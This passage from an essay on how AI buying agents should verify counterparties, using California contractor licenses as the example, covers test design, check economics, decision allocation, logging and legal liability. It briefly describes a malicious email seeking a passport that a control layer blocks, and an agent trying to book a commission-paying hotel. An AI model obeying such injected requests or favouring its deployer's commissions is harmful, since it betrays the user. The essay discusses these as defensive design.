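| California C-10 license | Covered | Not covered |
| Nevada C-2 license | Not covered | Covered |

Here the work is identical and both licenses are for electrical contracting, so an agent can fill in the table correctly only if it compares the state that issued each license with the job's location.

To separate noticing from seeking, researchers would run the same pairs with different amounts of evidence.

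| What the agent has | Right response to a covered job | Right response to an uncovered job | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The license record and the definition of its class | Accept | Refuse | Noticing |
| Only the license number, with a working register | Look it up, then accept | Look it up, then refuse | Seeking |
| Only the license number, with no register | Ask for more evidence | Ask for more evidence | Recognising that it doesn't know |

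An agent might wrongly accept 5% of the jobs the license doesn't cover when it is given the full record, but 40% when it has to use the register. That agent can evidently read a license, so its developer should work on getting it to look one up. If both figures were 40%, having to use the register would make little difference. The researchers should also log every search, because an agent can guess correctly without checking.

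The models in Xu and colleagues' study did much worse when they had no good alternative, so the test should show each bid both alone and next to a suitable rival. Earlier experiments also suggest including the line "state-licensed, electrical systems" in only some versions of the cover note, to measure how much a true but flattering description sways the agent.

The researchers should also record why an agent refuses. *SudoBench* classified 148 refusals in cases that tested the limits of an agent's permission, and found that only 71 were clearly about authorisation. An agent that turns down the C-7 bidder because the price seems high is right by luck, and would hire the same bidder at a lower price.

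The test would have to be fairly large. If an agent's true rate of false acceptance is 10%, measuring it to within three percentage points with 95% confidence takes about

1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 384

independent trials with uncovered jobs, for each model and each amount of evidence. A small test with a perfect score proves less than it seems to. An agent that makes no mistakes in 60 trials could still have an error rate of nearly 5%.

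Deciding the test's correct answers would take more care than building its software. For example, whether a general contractor may replace a panel depends on the rest of the contract, and an unlicensed painter may lawfully take a small job. An expert in the rules would have to decide each case in advance, and the first version of the test could leave out cases on which two experts disagree. California publishes its license classes and a free list of license holders, so researchers could copy the format of real records and fill it with invented firms.

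## How much to check, and when to ask the user

A homeowner's agent could spend a week on a single bidder, looking up the license, phoning the firm, writing to the insurer, tracing the owners and checking the bidding program's authority to act for the firm. Some of these checks take almost no effort, but others take more than they are worth, so the agent needs a rule for when to stop.

### When a check pays for itself

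A check is worth making if the loss it should prevent is greater than its own cost plus the expected cost of turning away good counterparties:

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × R

Here p is the chance that the counterparty is bad, d is the share of bad counterparties that the check catches, and L is the loss from dealing with a bad counterparty. The check costs c and wrongly rejects a share f of good counterparties, and each wrong rejection costs the user R.

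Suppose 3% of counterparties are bad, and a $2 check catches 80% of them but wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. The agent could use it on a $12,000 rewiring job, where rejecting a good electrician would cost the homeowner $200 in delay and a higher price. It could also use it on a $15 doormat, where rejecting a good shop and going to another would cost $1. In both cases, the buyer would lose the whole price to a bad counterparty.

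| | $12,000 rewiring | $15 doormat |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss avoided | 3% × 80% × $12,000 = $288.00 | 3% × 80% × $15 = $0.36 |
| Cost of the check | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Expected cost of false refusals | 97% × 5% × $200 = $9.70 | 97% × 5% × $1 = $0.05 |
| Net result | Gains $276.30 | Loses $1.69 |

The agent should check the electrician but buy the doormat without a check, because a check costs $2. If it cost five cents, checking would leave the homeowner about 26 cents better off even on the doormat.

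The 3% is a guess, as an agent's figure usually will be. This hardly matters for the rewiring job, because the check is worth doing if even one bidder in 800 is bad. But for a purchase of a few hundred dollars, a different guess could change whether the check is worth doing.

The agent should apply the rule again before each further check, because the first check has already removed most of the bad bidders. Only about 0.65% of those who pass are bad. Suppose calling the phone number in the license record costs $10 of somebody's time, catches half of the remaining bad bidders and wrongly rejects 2% of the good ones. The call still gains about $25 on the rewiring job. Looking up the license in a copy of the same register would gain nothing, because it would miss the same bad bidders.

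A failed check is also weaker evidence than it looks. Out of 10,000 bidders, the $2 check would reject 240 bad ones and 485 good ones, so two-thirds of the bidders it rejects are good. With $12,000 at stake, the agent still shouldn't hire a rejected bidder on a hunch, but it should ask for an explanation before moving on, because correcting a mistyped license number takes a minute and wrongly refusing a good bidder costs $200.

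### Where the rule fails

The rule assumes that the user is free to skip a check that isn't worth doing, but sometimes the law removes that choice. An American may not buy from a company under sanctions, even if the order is small. In California, an unlicensed electrician may not take the panel job, even when the rule would favor skipping the license check.

Physical danger is a problem for the rule because it can harm people outside the deal. L covers what the homeowner could lose, but an electrical fire can spread to the neighbours. A developer can require a minimum set of checks for electrical, gas and structural work instead of asking an agent to assign a monetary value to the neighbours' safety.

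An average is also of little use to someone who makes a deal only once. A wholesaler that buys cable every week can absorb an occasional bad order, but the homeowner has only one house. Some acts, such as sending a passport scan to a stranger, cost nothing but can't be undone. The agent should have a successful check or the user's approval before taking an irreversible step like that.

Fraudsters can adapt to the rule as well. With a $2 check and a $1 refusal cost, checking starts to pay at about $85, so a fraudster who works this out will charge $80. The agent can respond by checking some cheap purchases at random. Suppose a successful fraud earns $80 and getting caught costs the fraudster $320, perhaps because a marketplace keeps a deposit. If the agent checks a share q of its purchases, fraud stops paying when

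0.8q × $320 > (1 − 0.8q) × $80

which is true when q is above 25%. But if a fraudster who gets caught can open a new account for free, no amount of checking makes fraud unprofitable, since the failed attempts cost nothing and a few succeed.

### Software, the model and the user

In experiments, agents often overlooked conflicts or never looked for evidence. Any check that ordinary software can make should therefore run automatically, without relying on a language model to start it.

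| Who decides | What they decide | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed software | Facts with a definite answer | Whether the signature is valid, the license is active, the numbers match and the price is within the spending limit |
| The model | What words mean | Which license the job requires, and whether a class definition covers it |
| The user | Conflicts, exemptions and high stakes | Whether to rely on the small-job exemption, or to wait for an insurer's answer |

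In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose a strict way to enforce such a division. Their agent can't act directly. It sends each proposed action to a separate program, the Airlock, with a mathematical proof that the action stays within agreed limits. The Airlock performs the action only if the proof is correct.

In one worked example, a travel agency's agent arranges a trip for a family. It may commit at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. No formula can rate a hotel, so the two sides agree in advance on a model and a prompt whose rating will count. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission, but the hotel is rated 5, and asking again gives the same result. Later, a malicious email asks for the passport, and the Airlock blocks the transfer without needing to detect that the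 email is an attack.

A homeowner's agent could use a simpler version without proofs. The software that controls the payment card would release a deposit only after a fresh register lookup returned an active license in the required class, whatever the model had concluded about the bidder. But the model would still supply the required class, and if it entered C-7 for a panel, the software would enforce that mistake. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their system, which can enforce a badly written agreement but can't correct it.

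### Should the model ever accept a bidder alone?

The main argument for letting the agent decide without asking the user is practical. As Ciliberto and colleagues point out, a user who has to approve every action gains little by delegating. People who get many approval requests also tend to approve them without reading. Fixed rules can't handle every exemption, and a homeowner may not know whether a job needs a license.

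*AI Agents are not ready* makes the opposing argument from American agency law, under which a human agent owes the principal loyalty, care, disclosure and obedience. It argues that AI agents can't fulfil these duties and that the threat of liability doesn't deter them. *RAILS* (De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026), which proposes a system for settling agents' deals, adds that models acting as judges are biased by the order and length of what they read, and would treat a model's verdict as one signal among several. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, observes that agents struggle most in fields where nobody can check results automatically, such as law. Deciding whether a licensing exemption applies is a small legal task of this kind.

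People rely on programs that look up license numbers because those programs are accurate and testable, even though nobody can deter them. The objection that nobody can deter a model is therefore less serious than it sounds. A stronger objection is that nobody has measured how often models misjudge the scope of a genuine license.

A sensible compromise is to give the model more power to stop a deal than to make one. It could accept a counterparty without asking the user if every software check has passed and the purchase is small and reversible. It could also question or reject a counterparty that passed, but it could not treat a failed or missing check as a pass. Dangerous, permanent or expensive decisions would go to the user. Because a cautious model can still reject good counterparties, the agent should show the user which ones it rejected and why.

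An agent should ask the user questions the user can answer. For example, it could ask a homeowner whether they would rather wait until Thursday for a contractor's proof of insurance or take the next bid, which costs $300 more. Asking "Is this contractor all right?" is less useful because it leaves the whole judgment to someone with less information than the agent.

### What to record, and how to report a gap

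*Get In, Decide, Prove* (De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) describes a resort whose website gave a nightly rate and mentioned a mandatory charge but left out the tax. An agent with a fixed budget couldn't tell whether it could afford the stay. If it booked anyway and the bill went over budget, the agent would have the only record of what the page had displayed.

For each deal, the agent's software should save:

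- the job description and the license it requires, with the legal source, written before the agent opened any bids
- every page and credential the agent relied on, with its address and the time
- the offer and the other agent's mandate, as they stood at acceptance
- the result of each check, including the ones that failed and the ones it skipped
- who made the decision (a fixed rule, the model or the user), on what grounds, and which version of the model was running

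An agent's log isn't strong evidence in a dispute, because the agent's owner controls it. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues grade evidence by whether it comes from one side's account, the merchant's signature, an independent witness or the payment processor's records. It is therefore worth getting a signed offer from the electrician in addition to saving a copy of the web page.

The same researchers rate each term of a purchase as determinate, indeterminate or unknown. A refund rule is indeterminate if they read the merchant's pages and couldn't tell what the rule was, and unknown if they couldn't read the pages. An agent that reports something as "not verified" should say which of these two it means. If the board's site was down, the agent can try again in an hour. If the bidder's insurance certificate leaves out the expiry date, trying again won't help, and somebody has to ask the insurer.

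Gaps like these will be common. In a pilot with four large merchants, the published terms were never clear enough to confirm that a purchase met the buyer's conditions, though at one merchant they were clear enough to rule it out. The researchers could work out the full price at only 18 of 330 online stores. Their software identified itself as a bot, so a person with an ordinary browser might have found the full price at more of them.

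"Contractor verified" would conceal a gap of this sort. So would a score such as "92% verified", because the missing 8% might be the license. The agent could instead report to the homeowner like this:

> The bidder's C-10 license is active, according to the state board's site, which I checked at 9:14 this morning. I have not verified the liability insurance. The bidder sent a certificate, but the insurer has not confirmed it. If the policy has lapsed, you may have to pay for any damage yourself. The insurer's office opens at 8:00 tomorrow.

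### Who bears the loss

Suppose the agent skips these steps and hires an unlicensed electrician to replace a panel in California. The homeowner doesn't have to pay, according to CSLB's *Consequences of Contracting Without a License*, and can sue to recover everything already paid, according to *Hired an Unlicensed Contractor in California*, a guide from the law firm Bay Legal. These rights are of little use if the electrician has disappeared.

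A homeowner who hires an unlicensed contractor can be much worse off if a worker is injured. For workers' compensation, California treats an unlicensed contractor doing work that requires a license as the employee of whoever hired them. In *Fernandez v. Lawson*, a California Supreme Court case, a homeowner had hired an unlicensed tree-trimming firm, and both sides accepted that its injured worker counted as the homeowner's employee. A homeowner might have a defence if the contractor lied about having a license, which is another reason to save what a bidder writes.

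A third party injured by a contractor's work may sue the hirer for negligent selection, meaning a careless choice of contractor. The Minnesota Supreme Court recognised this claim in *Alonzo v. Menholt* in July 2024, as most US states already did. A farm had hired a neighbouring farm to haul sugar beets. The neighbour's driver, who had a suspended license and several convictions for impaired driving, crossed the centre line and hit another truck. The hiring farm had never asked how its neighbour chose drivers. The judges split evenly on whether the case should go to a jury, so the lower court's ruling for the hiring farm stood.

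The court looked to the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, to decide how much care a hirer owes. For simple, safe work, the hirer may assume that a contractor with a good reputation is competent. For highly dangerous work that takes special skill, the hirer may have to go to "considerable pains" to investigate. The hirer is also liable only if the harm comes from the flaw that made the choice careless. A homeowner who hired an unskilled electrician could be liable if bad wiring burned down a neighbour's garage, but probably not if the electrician backed a van into the neighbour's fence.

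The Minnesota court expected the heavier duty to fall mostly on professionals, because they understand the work and its risks. But if an agent can search a state register for any homeowner in seconds, a court might decide that a homeowner who skipped the search was careless, though this is unsettled.

Freight brokers got a clearer warning from the U.S. Supreme Court in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026). C.H. Robinson, a broker, had hired a trucking company with a "conditional" federal safety rating. One of the company's trucks hit Shawn Montgomery's stopped tractor-trailer, and he lost a leg. The court held unanimously that federal law doesn't block his negligent-hiring claim against C.H. Robinson, but it didn't decide whether the broker had been careless.

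In a separate opinion, Justice Kavanaugh expected brokers who act reasonably and use reputable carriers to win such cases. He also accepted that lawsuits, insurance and extra checking will raise prices. *Bad Match, Big Consequences* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring's advice to brokers, recommends a reasonable selection policy and a documented vetting process. If a broker's agent confirmed a carrier's number but skipped its safety rating, the record of that check would help the other side.

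### Does the user know what the agent has read?

Suppose an agent reads a complaint in an electrician's license record and doesn't tell the homeowner. If the agent were human, the law would often treat the homeowner as knowing about the complaint too, under a doctrine called imputation (DeMott 2003). Whether imputation applies to software is unsettled, and *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2025) cites earlier scholarship on the problem.

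*Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) argues for treating bots like people when deciding whether a website's terms are binding. Otherwise, a company could avoid being bound by even prominent terms by sending a bot to read them. The UN's trade law commission considered writing a rule about what the user of an automated system intends or knows, but left the matter to judges because legal requirements and circumstances vary so much (UNCITRAL, 2025).

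Imputation could penalise careful users. If one homeowner's agent reads the complaint and another's never opens the record, only the first homeowner is treated as knowing about it. This could matter for simple, safe work, where a hirer has no duty to investigate unless they know of a problem. It should matter much less for work on an electrical panel, because a hirer who had a duty to investigate can't use their failure to do so as an excuse.

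### Disowning the agent's decision

The homeowner will find it hard to blame the agent. UNCITRAL's model law, a template that countries can adopt, attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses it, even if the result was unexpected. An optional clause protects a user who couldn't reasonably have expected the action, if the other side knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. The clause might cover an order for 40 panels for one house, but probably not the choice of a contractor with the wrong license class, since a user can foresee that mistake.

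The model law identifies whose act it was and leaves liability to other rules. One such rule is in the California Civil Code, which since January 2026 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable or blame someone else's negligence.

It is also unclear when the homeowner can recover the loss from the company that built or runs the agent. *Acting with AI* (2026) starts from the legal difference between an employee, whose methods the employer controls, and an independent contractor, who chooses their own. It argues that when an agent chooses risky means by itself, liability should fall on its developer or deployer, not automatically on the user. Under that rule, a homeowner who asked for "a licensed electrician" would have a better case than one who told the agent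 to skip the license check. But the rule could also reward users for giving vague instructions.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) would place responsibility on whoever can best prevent or control the risk. The agent's provider would then be liable for acts outside the agent's permission and for missing logs. These are only proposals, and the provider's terms of service may limit what a user can recover. According to a summary by the law firm Wiggin, *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission of England and Wales, warns of "liability gaps", in which nobody is liable for the harm. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft standard terms for contracts between businesses, but the European Law Institute had not adopted them as of the May draft.

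### People whom strict checks shut out

Licensing keeps some capable people out of a trade. An applicant for a California contractor's license must pass a criminal background check and two exams, show four years of experience and post a bond, according to CSLB (2023). For a panel replacement, the agent has to accept that exclusion. But an agent can also shut out people who can legally work, such as a new firm with no reviews, a retired painter doing small jobs without a license, or a foreign supplier whose national register isn't online.

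The decision rule undercounts this harm because R includes only the buyer's loss from a refusal. The refused firm's loss is larger when many agents use the same check. If 20 homeowners judged a new firm independently, some would probably hire it despite its lack of reviews. Twenty copies of one agent may all refuse it for the same reason, so it never gets the first job it needs to earn a review.

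Missing evidence about a counterparty is not necessarily a sign of poor quality. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues found enough evidence to rank only 115 of 330 online stores, and those had a median score of about 90 out of 100. An agent that treated "unranked" as "bad" would have rejected the other 215 without knowing anything against them.

Where the law permits the deal, the agent can often limit the possible loss from a bad counterparty instead of demanding more proof. The simplest way is to pay in stages. California limits the deposit on a home improvement contract to $1,000 or 10% of the price, whichever is less, though CSLB's *What you should know Before Hiring A Contractor* notes an exception for contractors who have filed a special bond. If a fraudster can take only $1,000 of the $12,000, the $2 check gains about $12 instead of $276, so skipping it matters far less.

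Escrow protects both sides by having a third party hold the money until the job is done. But somebody still has to decide whether the job is done, as de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan stress. For the panel, the parties could agree to release the money when the city's building inspector approves the work, since neither of them controls the inspector.

Insurance can cover losses that a buyer couldn't recover from a small firm. *Delegation Rights* suggests that providers of high-risk agents might have to carry insurance or post a bond before certification. But that cost favours large companies, so small firms could still be excluded because they can't afford it.

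If a supplier has no track record, the agent can start with a small order. An electrical wholesaler's agent could buy $500 of cable from a new foreign factory, have a laboratory test it, and order more if the cable passes. This catches incompetence better than fraud, because a patient fraudster will deliver the first order perfectly. The agent should keep any advance payment below what the supplier could expect to earn by staying honest. If the factory makes $50 a month from the wholesaler and might keep the account for two years, it would lose about $1,200 by cheating, so a $5,000 prepayment could tempt it to take the money and not deliver.

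None of these arrangements makes dangerous work safe. Escrow can refund the price of a badly wired panel, but it can't undo the damage from a fire. These arrangements can replace a credential altogether only in ordinary, low-risk work. For example, the homeowner can safely offer the $600 bedroom job to the retired painter, who has no license or reviews, by paying once the paint is dry.
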